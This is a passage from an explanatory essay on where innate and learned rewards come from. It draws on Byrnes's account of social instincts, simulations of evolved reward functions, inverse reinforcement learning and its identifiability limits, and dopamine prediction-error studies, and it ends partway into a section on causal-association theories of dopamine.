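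Rigoli suggests that acquired rewards evolved because they make decisions easier. A person who wants money for its own sake doesn't have to work out every time what the money will buy. He also speculates about how people acquire abstract values. A child who wins approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents might come to value each of these, and then generalize to valuing "respecting tradition" in new situations. No experiment has tested this, and most work on conditioned reinforcement has used lights and sounds.

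### Wanting what other people want

Conditioned reinforcement always starts from some other reward. Rigoli proposes a second process, imitative incentive learning, that doesn't need one. In this process, a person watches someone pursue a thing, infers that the other person wants it for its own sake, and comes to want it too.

In a 1961 experiment, Albert Bandura and colleagues had children watch an adult attack a doll and be neither rewarded nor punished for it. The children later attacked the doll more often than children who hadn't seen an adult do so. Some psychologists explain imitation as automatic copying of movements, and others as a way of bonding with the person imitated. Rigoli argues that neither explanation covers every case, because people sometimes copy the goal rather than the movements, even when nobody is there to bond with. Perhaps the children inferred that the adult wanted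 to damage the doll, and adopted that aim.

Most of the evidence for this process has other explanations. In an experiment by Najar and colleagues (2020), people became more likely to choose a picture after seeing someone else choose it. But the pictures led to money, so participants may only have learned which picture paid better. Another study found that reading about someone trying to earn money made people pursue money more, but only if they already cared about it, which is, if anything, evidence against the idea.

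The best evidence comes from Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008), who gave children aged three to five a plastic disc for each correct response on a task. The discs did not improve the children's performance. The children then watched other children receive discs but could not see what those children did to get them. Afterwards, the discs did improve their performance. Rigoli concludes that the disc had become an end in itself, since the children had never seen it lead to anything else. That may be right, but the children may have guessed that something adults hand out must be useful, which would make the disc a means. Or they may have disliked going without what others had, in which case the disc's appeal would come from an older social reward.

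### Keeping a caregiver's values

Praise and smiles raise a problem for any account in which children learn values from adults, because these rewards stop when the adult leaves, and what they taught should then fade. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner studied this problem with a simulated learner that can turn or move forward on a grid of 25 squares. Each step forward subtracts 0.045 from the learner's reward, and a simulated caregiver adds 0.4 when the learner reaches a green square. Ignoring the slight discount on later rewards, a learner four steps away gains 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 by going there. Once the caregiver has gone, the same trip loses 0.18, so the best policy is to stop moving forward. An ordinary learner did well for 6,000 episodes with the caregiver present, then quickly unlearned the behaviour after the caregiver left.

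The researchers then gave the learner a second neural network, which learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the situation and the action. The total reward became:

U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

Here Rₑ is the reward from the environment (the penalty for moving), Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the second network's prediction of Rₛ. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when the caregiver is absent, so the prediction replaces the caregiver's reward once the caregiver leaves. With this addition, the learner kept reaching the green square as reliably as if the caregiver had stayed.

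The learner could also learn new things from its internal reward alone. After training with one obstacle on the grid, it practised with five, guided only by that reward. It did better than a learner that had stopped learning after the first stage, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of a learner that still received the real reward. The internal reward can carry over to new grids more easily than a habit because it only has to detect arrival at the green square, whereas a habit has to contain a route. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a second player reached a goal, which required moving a boulder out of that player's way, and the learner internalized this reward too.

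Internalization can also go wrong. When the researchers trained the second network on a twelfth of the data, the learner reached the green square less often after the caregiver left, even though its internal reward rose. In some cases it moved in loops that the faulty network rated highly. A child who misunderstood what its parents were praising might similarly become devoted to the wrong thing.

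The simulation shows that an internal copy of a caregiver's rewards can be enough to preserve a value, though not that children have such a copy. The result also depends on the choice to train the copy, the second network, only on rewards from when the caregiver was present. If it had kept learning in the caregiver's absence, it would presumably have learned a value of zero for the green square.

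If any of these processes works in people, adult motives don't show directly which rewards are innate. Rigoli imagines a man who wants to play basketball. He may want to because people have praised him for it, or because his friends all want to play. Rigoli thinks it is probably impossible to find out which explanation is right in an everyday case like this. He even allows that curiosity, which most lists treat as basic, may be better described as acquired. Adults can also seek out something that was innately unpleasant, as the example of chilli shows.

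But learning can't account for everything. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner assume that their learner finds the caregiver's feedback rewarding from the start. This feedback is a number in the simulation, but in life it may be a smile, a letter or a friend's silence, and a child has to learn a great deal before it can tell that any of these means approval.

### Turner's argument that genes cannot detect learned concepts

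Turner argues that genes cannot build a circuit that detects thoughts about death, family or someone else's higher status and responds to them with reward or fear. Applied to a friend's approval, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People learn the concept of a friend's approval during their lives, along with most of their other concepts.
2. Where the brain stores a learned concept, and in what form, is not predictable before the learning takes place.
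3. To build a circuit that responds to something in the brain, genes need it to have a predictable location and form.
4. Therefore genes cannot build a circuit that detects the thought of a friend's approval and rewards it.

Turner supports the first premise by suggesting that the cortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of this learning, probably starts out in a random state. One objection to the second premise is that most people may store the concept of a person in roughly the same part of the brain. Turner replies that in people blind from birth, tasks are divided very differently among brain areas. A circuit connected to the usual place would miss the concept in them, so they would not develop whatever concern for others depends on that circuit.

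The third premise allows simple innate detectors. The nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in a predictable place, so genes could build a circuit that responds to cute faces. The argument applies only to concepts with no fixed sensory pattern, and a friend's approval seems to be one.

One critic replied that evolution solves the problem with rough stand-ins. A newly hatched chick follows almost any large thing that moves nearby, which is normally its parent, and so has time to learn what the parent looks like. The method fails when the moving thing is not the parent, and chicks have attached themselves to humans and even gliders. Turner answered that imprinting begins with something the chick can see, so it doesn't involve an inaccessible concept. It is much harder to say what stand-in could identify the thought that someone is cheating you.

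Another critic pointed out that animals had circuits for regulating the body long before they had a cortex. The cortex learns to predict signals from these older circuits and so becomes connected to them. For example, thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon triggers the body's chemical fear response. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that such connections give genes access to abstract concepts.

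Turner has not been certain of the conclusion either. In August 2022, Turner put the chance that genes gain access to several interesting kinds of thought at about 3%. By October 2024, Turner had raised it to 30%, because researchers had found a way to make an artificial network learn chosen things in roughly chosen places, and genes might conceivably do something similar. The argument is only against direct detection, so it does not exclude a simple innate detector that trains something more sophisticated.

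### Byrnes's detectors and predictors

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to inform AI safety, has developed a detailed proposal of this kind. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024), he accepts that learned concepts reach the rest of the brain without labels. He divides the brain into a part that learns, including the cortex and the amygdala, and a part that genes specify, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The innate part contains crude detectors and produces the rewards.

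Byrnes's simplest example is a spider. He thinks a circuit in the brainstem responds to certain patterns of shape and movement by triggering alarm and a negative reward. The circuit will mistakenly respond to a centipede and miss an odd-looking venomous spider that keeps still. It also can't respond to the words "there's a spider behind you", although people find them alarming too.

Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* (2025) that this fear would not last if it came only from ordinary learning. Suppose that seeing a spider brings a reward of −1, and that the words start with a value of −0.8 because they bring spiders to mind. If the words themselves bring no negative reward, each uneventful warning moves their value towards 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value is about −0.1 after twenty warnings. The person has then learned that an unseen spider is harmless, so they could deal with spiders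 by closing their eyes.

Byrnes's solution extends the reward as well as the expectation of reward. He proposes small learning circuits, called short-term predictors, that receive information about what a person is thinking and learn to predict the brainstem's reaction. After some experience with spiders, a predictor responds to the thought of one, and its output can set off the reaction without a spider in view. If the warning now brings a reward of −0.8, that reward matches the value of −0.8, so the error is 0 and the fear remains. The predictor finds the concept of a spider by learning, so genes do not have to specify where it is.

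A predictor could still learn the wrong association. Someone might be daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears in the corner of their eye. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem forces attention onto the spider, and that the predictor learns only while the person is attending to what they see. The person would then come to fear spiders and cobwebs rather than Taylor Swift, and imagining a spider when none is there wouldn't undo the learning.

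### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes applies the same idea to other people. He thinks the brainstem has crude detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and eye contact, which switch on a signal meaning roughly "this concerns another person". Predictors can also switch the signal on when the other person is absent, such as when someone thinks of a friend.

The innate part of the brain also needs a way to tell how the other person feels. According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a predictor first learns from one's own experience which thoughts accompany pleasure or distress. When the signal for another person comes on, attention briefly leaves one's own body. Any thought about feelings at that moment is probably about the other person, so the predictor's output roughly indicates how they feel. If an employee notices that the boss looks stressed, the circuit can register stress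 without any concept of a boss. It could not register that the boss was looking at a saxophone, because it has no innate signal for saxophones.

Whether another person's pleasure is rewarding then depends on whether the brain treats them as a friend or an enemy, and how rewarding it is depends on how important they seem. In *Social drives 1* Byrnes divides the results into four kinds of reward:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
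|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: their happiness is rewarding and their suffering unpleasant | Approval: their being pleased with you is rewarding |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: their suffering is rewarding | Provocation: picking a fight with them is rewarding |

On this account, genes can make a friend's approval rewarding without containing a description of approval or adding a circuit for it. Someone who makes eye contact or says "hey" is nearly always thinking about the person they are addressing, so if they also look pleased, they are probably pleased with that person. The existing circuit responds only to a friend's apparent pleasure, but it responds most strongly when that pleasure is about oneself, so people learn to seek approval.

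Imagined approval can also be rewarding. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans can put on a pair and enjoy imagining what the friends would say. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls this pride and guesses that some people give themselves small doses of it thousands of times a day.

This is a different answer to the problem of the absent caregiver. Byrnes holds that people unlearn a desire once it stops predicting reward, so a stored copy of a parent's preferences would not be enough. In Byrnes's account, a child stays honest when alone because imagining the parent's approval still brings some reward. The two accounts could in principle make different predictions about a child who had stopped caring what its parents thought. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner would go on pursuing the old goal, whereas a child of the kind Byrnes describes should gradually drop it, unless it imagined someone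 else's approval instead.

Byrnes's account gives another reason not to assume that adult motives are innate. He imagines a woman, Phoebe, who hardly reacts to people in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact. Her innate circuit is active mostly when others are thinking about her, so she grows up caring more about admiration than about other people's welfare. Someone with the same circuit but a different pattern of reactions might become compassionate instead. Researchers using a questionnaire would probably list admiration and compassion as two basic motives, although both come from one circuit.

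Some critics doubt that sympathy needs an innate circuit. Beren Millidge, whom Byrnes quotes in *Against empathy-by-default*, argued in 2023 that empathy follows naturally from the way brains learn to predict reward. A learner that has come to dislike its own pain will tend to react to the similar sight of someone else's. Byrnes replies that brains easily learn to treat similar things differently, just as someone can like feta and dislike tofu. The learner's dislike of another person's pain would disappear, because the other person's injury doesn't hurt the learner. This seems right if the learner has enough experience to separate the two cases and gets no other reward for helping others.

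Another objection, from a reader of *Social drives 2* (2025), is that the desire for approval can't explain how people began punishing others for breaking norms, even harmless ones about clothes. People might punish to win approval, but this works only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that the punisher supports the norm. Byrnes answered that people first get angry for ordinary reasons, as when one sister wants sushi and the other wants pizza. Everyone then notices that anger at someone usually means disapproval of what they are doing, and can use anger to show which side they are on. This answer is plausible, but Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out how the first quarrel turns one sister into the other's enemy.

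### How much of this has neural evidence

Byrnes is most confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, somewhat less confident about the role of attention, and least confident about the circuit for sympathy and approval. The evidence from the brain is similarly uneven. The hypothalamus contains two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, one active in hunger and the other after eating. Byrnes models the switch between friend and enemy on this pair, but in the discussion of *Social drives 2* he says that the neurons for friend and enemy are, as far as he knows, "not yet known to science".

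Byrnes suggests that the visual detectors may be in the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that processes what the eyes see, though he isn't sure and distrusts some of the published studies. He names several areas that might contain the predictors, including the amygdala, without settling on one. Researchers have found that activity in the locus coeruleus, a tiny group of neurons that controls arousal, can rise and fall within half a second. That is fast enough for the role Byrnes proposes for arousal, which is to make important people's feelings count for more, but it doesn't show that arousal has this role.

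Experiments on animal behaviour give Byrnes's proposal some indirect support. Rats will free a trapped companion, but only if they are on friendly terms with it. Byrnes acknowledges in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that this could have a simpler explanation, such as an innate reward for hearing another rat's happy squeaks. The proposal shows how genes could make a friend's approval rewarding despite Turner's argument, but it is still a conjecture that human brains work this way.

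The number of innate circuits is also uncertain. Byrnes estimates that humans have dozens of innate drives, and thinks play, loneliness, love and lust each have their own circuits. He likes the idea that a single circuit explains compassion, status-seeking and obedience to norms, but concedes in *Social drives 1* that there could equally well have been two, three or seven.

In an online exchange he also considered ranking all the innate circuits by how much they contribute to human social emotions. He thought it possible that the top one, two or three would reproduce the most important features of social life, with perhaps 500 others adding subtle details. If so, a very short list of innate social rewards could be approximately right, though an exact list might have to include such subtle effects as that of a stranger's smell on someone's mood.

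## Why neither evolution nor behaviour fixes the reward function

Nobody has yet found most of the circuits that Byrnes proposes, so it would help to work out the innate rewards without finding the circuits first. One method is to ask which rewards would have helped people's ancestors to leave descendants, since natural selection shaped the reward function. Another is to infer the rewards from what people do, since rewards also shape behaviour. Researchers have defined both methods mathematically, which makes it possible to see where each one falls short.

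### The best reward for a given learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat evolution as a search for a good reward function. They start with a learner, a range of environments in which it might be born, and a measure of fitness, F. The learner receives a reward function r and spends its life in one environment, which produces a history h of everything it observed and did. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest fitness on average:

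r* = the r that maximizes the average of F(h) over all the environments

Evolution searches for a reward function that works across environments, and within that search each learner searches for behaviour that works in its own environment. It makes sense for an animal to be born liking sugar, which is nourishing everywhere, but it has to learn where the fruit trees are because their location varies.

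The obvious candidate for r* is fitness, for example a reward of 1 for each child and 0 for everything else. Because r* is the best of the candidates, it can't do worse than this function. Singh and colleagues ran simulations to find out whether r* does better.

Their first simulated world is a grid of 36 squares, with walls dividing it into four rooms. One corner always has food and another always has water, but which corners these are varies between environments. Eating adds 1 to the learner's fitness, and a step later the learner is hungry again. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty learner can't eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. Each learner lived for 75,000 steps.

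The best function they found gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. Relieving thirst was therefore worth 0.04 to a hungry learner, although water contributed nothing to fitness directly. Every function that beat the best fitness-based reward included a penalty for thirst. Some penalties were so large that learners rarely went thirsty but spent too little time eating.

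A second experiment concerned play. Singh and colleagues describe it in more detail in their later paper. Two boxes stood in corners of the same grid. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped almost as soon as the learner opened the box, so the learner had to eat at once. In one version, the boxes held food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half.

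Of 54,000 reward functions, the best in each version made opening a box rewarding in itself. In the second version, learners with this reward opened empty boxes for the first half of their lives, so they had already learned to open boxes when the food appeared. Learners with a fitness-based reward only began to learn how to use boxes then. They also tended to wait beside one box until it closed again, which took ten steps on average, although walking to the other box usually took fewer.

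The best reward for play also depended on the world. In the first version, when one box was already open, opening the other was worth 0.25 more to a hungry learner than leaving it closed, but in the second it was worth only 0.04 more. These numbers come from a coarse search, so the exact values don't mean much. Still, the learner was the same in both versions, and only how long it lived and when food became available changed.

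### Rewards that make up for a learner's limits

In the third experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. The bird can't see a worm until it gets there, and when it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. It plans ahead using what it has learned about the world, but it doesn't consider where it has just been. So it expects worms wherever it has found them before, even where it has just eaten one.

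With a reward only for eating, the bird got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in a life of 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate about 60. The researchers then looked for the best combination of a reward for eating and a reward for doing something it hadn't done recently. They found:

reward = 0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. If the bird repeats an action immediately, c is 1 and the second term is 0. If it waits ten steps, the second term is 0.989 × 0.9 = 0.89, about six times the reward for a worm. The bird with this reward ate about 409 worms.

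The bird needs this strong taste for variety because of a flaw in how it plans. Singh and colleagues conclude that compensating for such limits is a major function of rewards like curiosity. They add that a reward for fitness alone would be enough if the learner had a reliable learning method, full information about its situation, a world that stayed the same, and enough time to learn the best behaviour. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom they quote, argue similarly that someone who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by caring only about descendants, while caring about food and sex helps people who lack that understanding to leave more.

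### What evolution leaves open

This framework could in principle supply several parts of a finished specification at once. In the thirst experiment, a single search produced the triggers, their magnitudes and how they combine. Doing the same for humans would require knowing what kind of learner a human is, and researchers disagree about this. A learner that permanently keeps a caregiver's values, like Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's, could manage with less innate reward for approval than one that drops those values when they stop bringing reward, as Byrnes thinks people do.

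The search also needs a list of candidate triggers. Singh and colleagues let the reward depend only on hunger, thirst and the state of the boxes, so their search could not have discovered a reward for anything else. For humans, the candidates are whatever genes can build a detector for, and Turner and Byrnes disagree about what that includes. The environments are also uncertain, because people's ancestors lived in many places over a very long time and left little evidence of their social lives. Even a perfect calculation would give the best reward function, which natural selection may never have reached.

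Evolutionary theory is more useful for explaining items already on the list. The boxes experiment shows how a reward for exploring, like the one Butler's monkeys seemed to have, could evolve even if exploring has no benefit until much later. Singh and colleagues also deny that there is a sharp line between rewards such as sex and rewards such as play. Sex is more directly connected with reproduction, but both only predict it.

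If a reward can be useful through a long chain of consequences, a theorist can find an evolutionary purpose for almost any motive, including learned ones, which makes it difficult to exclude any. The evolutionary function of each motive on Kenrick and colleagues' list is a reason to take it seriously, but it doesn't show that the motive has its own reward.

Another difficulty would remain even if we knew more about the past. Fitness depends on what an animal does, so natural selection cannot favour one of two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour throughout life. How much this matters depends on how different two such functions can be.

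### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. The input is an environment and a policy, which is a rule for what the agent does in each state. The output is a reward function under which that policy is the best available.

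The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. A monk and a banker would both be earning the maximum, since nothing either of them could do would earn more than 0. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This excludes zero reward everywhere, under which all policies earn the same. But many other reward functions also fit the behaviour, and the agent's real one might have a smaller margin than the one this rule selects.

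Later methods assume that the agent makes large mistakes less often than small ones. In the usual model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliable the agent is. If one option is worth 9, another is worth 5, and β is 0.5, the agent chooses the better option 88% of the time. If both were worth 0, it would choose each half the time, so an observer who sees 88% can rule out a reward of zero everywhere. How often an agent makes mistakes therefore shows how much better one option is than another.

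### Moving the reward from the meal to the market

Even with this extra information, an observer can't always tell which event is rewarding. Suppose a person at home can go to the market, which brings no reward, and then to a meal, which brings 10. They can also go straight to a snack, which brings 5. With γ at 0.9, the route through the market is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the person goes to the market.

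Now give each place a number Φ, called its potential, and add the following to the reward for every move from a place s to a place s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here F is the extra reward, not fitness. If the market has a potential of 10 and everywhere else has 0, the rewards change as follows.

| Move | Original reward | Extra reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to market | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
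| Market to meal | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Home to snack | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 5 |

The market route is now worth 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 and the snack is still worth 5. These values haven't changed, so the person makes the same choice, and someone who makes mistakes makes them equally often. But the reward has moved from the meal to the market. A psychologist working from the first function would put food on the innate list, while one working from the second might put crowds or market stalls on it and would conclude that a meal after shopping is worth nothing.

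The trick works because the potential a person gains on arriving somewhere cancels the potential they lose on leaving. Only the potential of the starting point remains, and it changes the value of every route by the same amount. If home had a potential of 3, the market route would be worth 6 and the snack 2, so the difference would still be 4.

This is called potential-based shaping. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that it never changes which policy is best, and that no other kind of added reward has this guarantee in every environment. They wanted a safe way to give artificial learners hints, but the result also limits what anyone can infer about a natural learner.

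Shaping can also make an innate reward look like an innate expectation. Suppose one infant is born with the extra reward for reaching the market, and another is born without it but already expects something worth 10 to follow from being there. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that two such learners revise their estimates in the same way throughout their lives. Under many ways of choosing actions, nobody could tell them apart by watching. So a newborn that likes voices might find them rewarding, or might be born expecting them to lead to something good.

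This equivalence has a limit. The effect of a shaping reward on behaviour wears off as the learner gains experience, just as the effect of a mistaken expectation does, but Singh and colleagues point out that exploration stays rewarding. So at least some innate rewards are probably more than helpful expectations.

### How much behaviour can determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains uncertain about an agent's reward function when an observer knows the environment and has unlimited data. If the agent always acts optimally, the observer learns only which actions are best. In the market example, the meal could be worth 6 or 6 million, because either value would make the trip worthwhile.

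If an agent makes mistakes according to the formula above, its behaviour reveals more about its reward function, but shaping remains possible, as does a second kind of ambiguity. Suppose an animal pulls a lever that delivers juice half the time and water half the time. The reward might be 10 for juice and 0 for water, or 6 for juice and 4 for water. The average is 5 in both cases, and only the average affects how the animal behaves towards this lever.

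The difference appears when the odds change. If a new lever delivers juice 90% of the time, the first reward function gives it a value of 9 and the second gives it 5.8. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward function fitting all of an agent's behaviour in one environment can be wrong by any amount about actions that have different consequences in another. The proof assumes that the reward can vary with an action's outcome, as it does with juice and water.

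Engineers can often ignore these ambiguities, because most of the reward functions that fit the data will work equally well if a machine only has to do the best thing in the same environment. But a list of innate rewards should tell us what people would come to value if they had grown up differently, so the reward function has to be right even in environments where nobody has observed people.

Comparisons are more informative than actions. Researchers could ask people which of two short sequences of events is better and record how often they give each answer. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited answers would determine the reward of every possible event, but only if people's mistakes follow the formula exactly. They acknowledge that real people's mistakes don't. An adult's comparisons would also reflect decades of learning, as answers to Reiss's questionnaire do.

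### When the agent may be irrational

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts.

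Consider again the person who goes to the market and eats the meal. There are at least three explanations:

- The person wants the meal and is good at getting what they want.
- The person hates the meal and would prefer the snack, but always picks the worst option available.
- The person doesn't care about anything, and going to the market is just what they do.

All three explanations fit everything the person does, however long anyone watches. The second reverses both the reward function and the planner, and the two reversals cancel. The third attributes all the behaviour to the planner, so the reward function can be zero.

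Armstrong and Mindermann show that the last two explanations, which most people would reject as needlessly complicated, are hardly more complex than the first. They use a standard measure of complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A program for the first explanation needs only a couple of minus signs to become a program for the second. A program for the third can use the first program to work out the person's behaviour, then specify that the person would behave that way whatever the rewards were. Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to prefer the sensible first explanation.

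They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the third one, because it must include details of human irrationality. The second explanation must include the same details, so it is about as long as the first. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the reason for this difference. People from different cultures also judge the same behaviour differently, so the explanation would have to include the standards of whoever was judging. The evidence for this conjecture is informal, but the main result doesn't depend on it. Even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, it would be shorter by only a few symbols, and the exact number would depend on the programming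 language.

Part of this problem goes away if the question is about innate reward rather than preferences in general. Butlin defines the reward function by its role in learning. An event counts as a reward if it leads a person to do more of whatever produced it, and putting a minus sign on its number doesn't change that. The definition also rules out the person who doesn't care about anything, because they never learn from rewards. But it relies on an assumption about how people learn, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some such assumption has to come from outside the behaviour.

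The definition doesn't help with ordinary biases. Suppose the person takes the snack. Perhaps the snack is worth 10 to them, more than the 9 they could get by going to the market. Or perhaps the snack is worth 5 and they are impatient, with a γ of 0.4, so a meal worth 10 is worth only 4 from home. The observer can't tell from this choice whether the reward or the discount rate is unusual.

False beliefs cause the same problem. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) imagines a shopper who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label.

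### What further evidence could settle

One reply is to watch people in more environments. If someone started serving the meal at home, a person who finds food rewarding would stay in and eat it, whereas a person who finds markets rewarding would still go out. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Amin and Singh that an observer who could watch an optimal agent in every possible environment would learn its reward function, except for its scale and an added constant.

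However, the result assumes that a place or event has the same reward however the agent got there. The shaped function in the table violates this assumption. It gives 0 for a meal after a trip to the market, but would give 10 for the same meal at home, because the person would not have to leave a place with a potential of 10. Someone with this function would behave like a food lover in every environment. A theorist can dismiss the function as contrived, and it would be surprising if genes had built it, but the person's behaviour does not rule it out.

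Observing behaviour in more environments does not separate Armstrong and Mindermann's three explanations, because all three predict the same behaviour in every environment. It does help in the lever example, where an animal's behaviour towards a second lever with different odds would show whether juice was worth 10 or 6.

The lecture course *Reinforcement Learning* also suggests another reply, which is to intervene instead of waiting for a revealing situation. Psychologists were doing this long before anyone posed the inverse problem. Sheffield and Roby separated sweetness from nourishment, Harlow separated milk from soft cloth, and Parkinson and colleagues made the sugar unattractive while leaving its cue alone. Each experiment separated two things that normally occur together, and ruled out an explanation that ordinary behaviour would not have ruled out. But such an experiment tests only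 one pair of candidates at a time, and it would be unethical to raise human infants with wire mothers, as Harlow did with monkeys.

A third reply is to identify people's biases separately and allow for them. If other evidence shows that someone is very impatient, an observer can take that into account when interpreting their choice to take the snack. Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann describe, built models that infer a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. This works better than treating all mistakes as random, because a person who makes the same mistake every day will otherwise seem to want the result.

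A correction for people's biases is only as accurate as the model of those biases, and psychologists have described a great many. Any simple model of how people turn rewards into actions will be partly wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) deals with this problem alongside the ambiguity of the reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, since behaviour alone can't support these judgements, people must share assumptions about what a reasonable person wants. Researchers could try to identify these assumptions and build them into their methods. These methods might well recover what people want, but shared assumptions about adults are not evidence about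 what infants find rewarding.

### Learned values in people, worms and mice

Inverse reinforcement learning may also recover people's preferences instead of the reward function that helped to produce them. De Font-Reaulx argues that it does, and gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. An algorithm might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she values it only because she doesn't want the flu. An algorithm that knew what vaccines do could consider that explanation, but it would then face the same choice as between the meal and the market.

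Research on animals has the same difficulty. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (2018), Yamaguchi and colleagues applied the method to the roundworm *C. elegans*. Worms that have been fed at a certain temperature later move towards it, and worms that have starved at it move away. The researchers inferred that fed worms respond to both the temperature and how quickly it is changing, whereas starved worms respond only to the temperature. This is a useful description of how the worms navigate, but the two groups differ because one was fed and the other starved, so the inferred rewards include the effects of experience.

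In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) modelled the reward of mice exploring a labyrinth as a mixture of maps, each giving a number to every place in the maze. They let the mixture change over time because a mouse may want different things at different moments. But mice have no innate desire to reach a particular place in a maze. If a thirsty mouse's map gives a high number to the place with water, the innate reward is presumably for drinking, and researchers know this from other experiments on thirst rather than from the map.

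## What brain signals show about reward

Behaviour can't always show whether the meal or the market is rewarding, but a brain recording might. Since the 1990s neuroscientists have known that dopamine neurons, cells deep in the brain that release dopamine into many other regions, carry a signal that closely resembles a quantity in reinforcement learning. However, the signal seems to be the temporal-difference error, which the brain has to calculate from a reward it already has, rather than the reward itself. The circuits for hunger and thirst are closer to where the reward originates.

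### The juice and the light

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys with the mathematics of temporal-difference learning. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then got a drop of fruit juice. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on instead, and the juice no longer affected their firing. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its normal rate when the juice should have arrived.

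These results match the error term. If the juice has a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, an untrained monkey expects nothing, so the error at the juice is 1 − 0 = 1. A trained monkey expects the juice, so the error is 1 − 1 = 0, or 0 − 1 = −1 if the juice doesn't come. The light gives no reward itself but predicts a reward of 1, and the trained monkey can't predict when the light will appear, so the error at the light is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1.

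Between 55% and 80% of the neurons responded in this way. Other evidence had already linked dopamine to reward. Rats press a bar to stimulate pathways associated with these neurons, often choosing this over food or sex. Animals given a drug that blocks dopamine receptors learn more slowly to press a bar for food.

### Why the error doesn't reveal the reward

The model that Schultz and colleagues propose needs a measure of reward to calculate the error, but it doesn't explain how the brain produces that measure. Rewards of different sizes can also produce the same error. An error of 1 could come from juice worth 1 that the monkey didn't expect, or from juice worth 3 when it expected 2. The neurons also responded alike to juice and to a morsel of apple. Schultz and colleagues conclude that the cells emit an excellent teaching signal "without indicating further details about the appetitive event".

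Someone who recorded only from trained monkeys would list the light as an innate reward and leave out the juice. The neurons fire in response to the light, which is an acquired reward, but not to the juice, which is a much better candidate for an innate one.

Testing animals that have no expectations yet would avoid this mistake, since their error equals the reward, but an animal might be born with expectations. The two infants in the market example, one with an innate reward and the other with an innate expectation, would have identical errors at every step, so no one could tell which was which even from a perfect recording of the error.

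The signal does contain some information about magnitudes. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* reports recordings from 83 dopamine neurons while cues announced gambles for juice. One gamble paid 0.1 or 0.4 ml, another 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and a third 0.9 or 1.2 ml. Each result was 0.15 ml above or below the average for its gamble, so if the responses depended only on that difference in millilitres, they would have been the same for all three gambles. The responses instead reflected marginal utility, which is how much a little more juice is worth to the animal given how much it is already getting. The brain has therefore converted juice into something like worth before it calculates the error. This helps to describe the reward from juice, but only for animals with long training and only for comparing amounts of juice.

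### Looking backwards for causes

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct challenge to the prediction-error account. It proposes that an animal learns by looking back from a reward to what came before it. If a sound precedes rewards more often than chance would explain, the animal treats the sound as a cause. In this theory, called ANCCR, dopamine signals that an event is worth finding a cause for.

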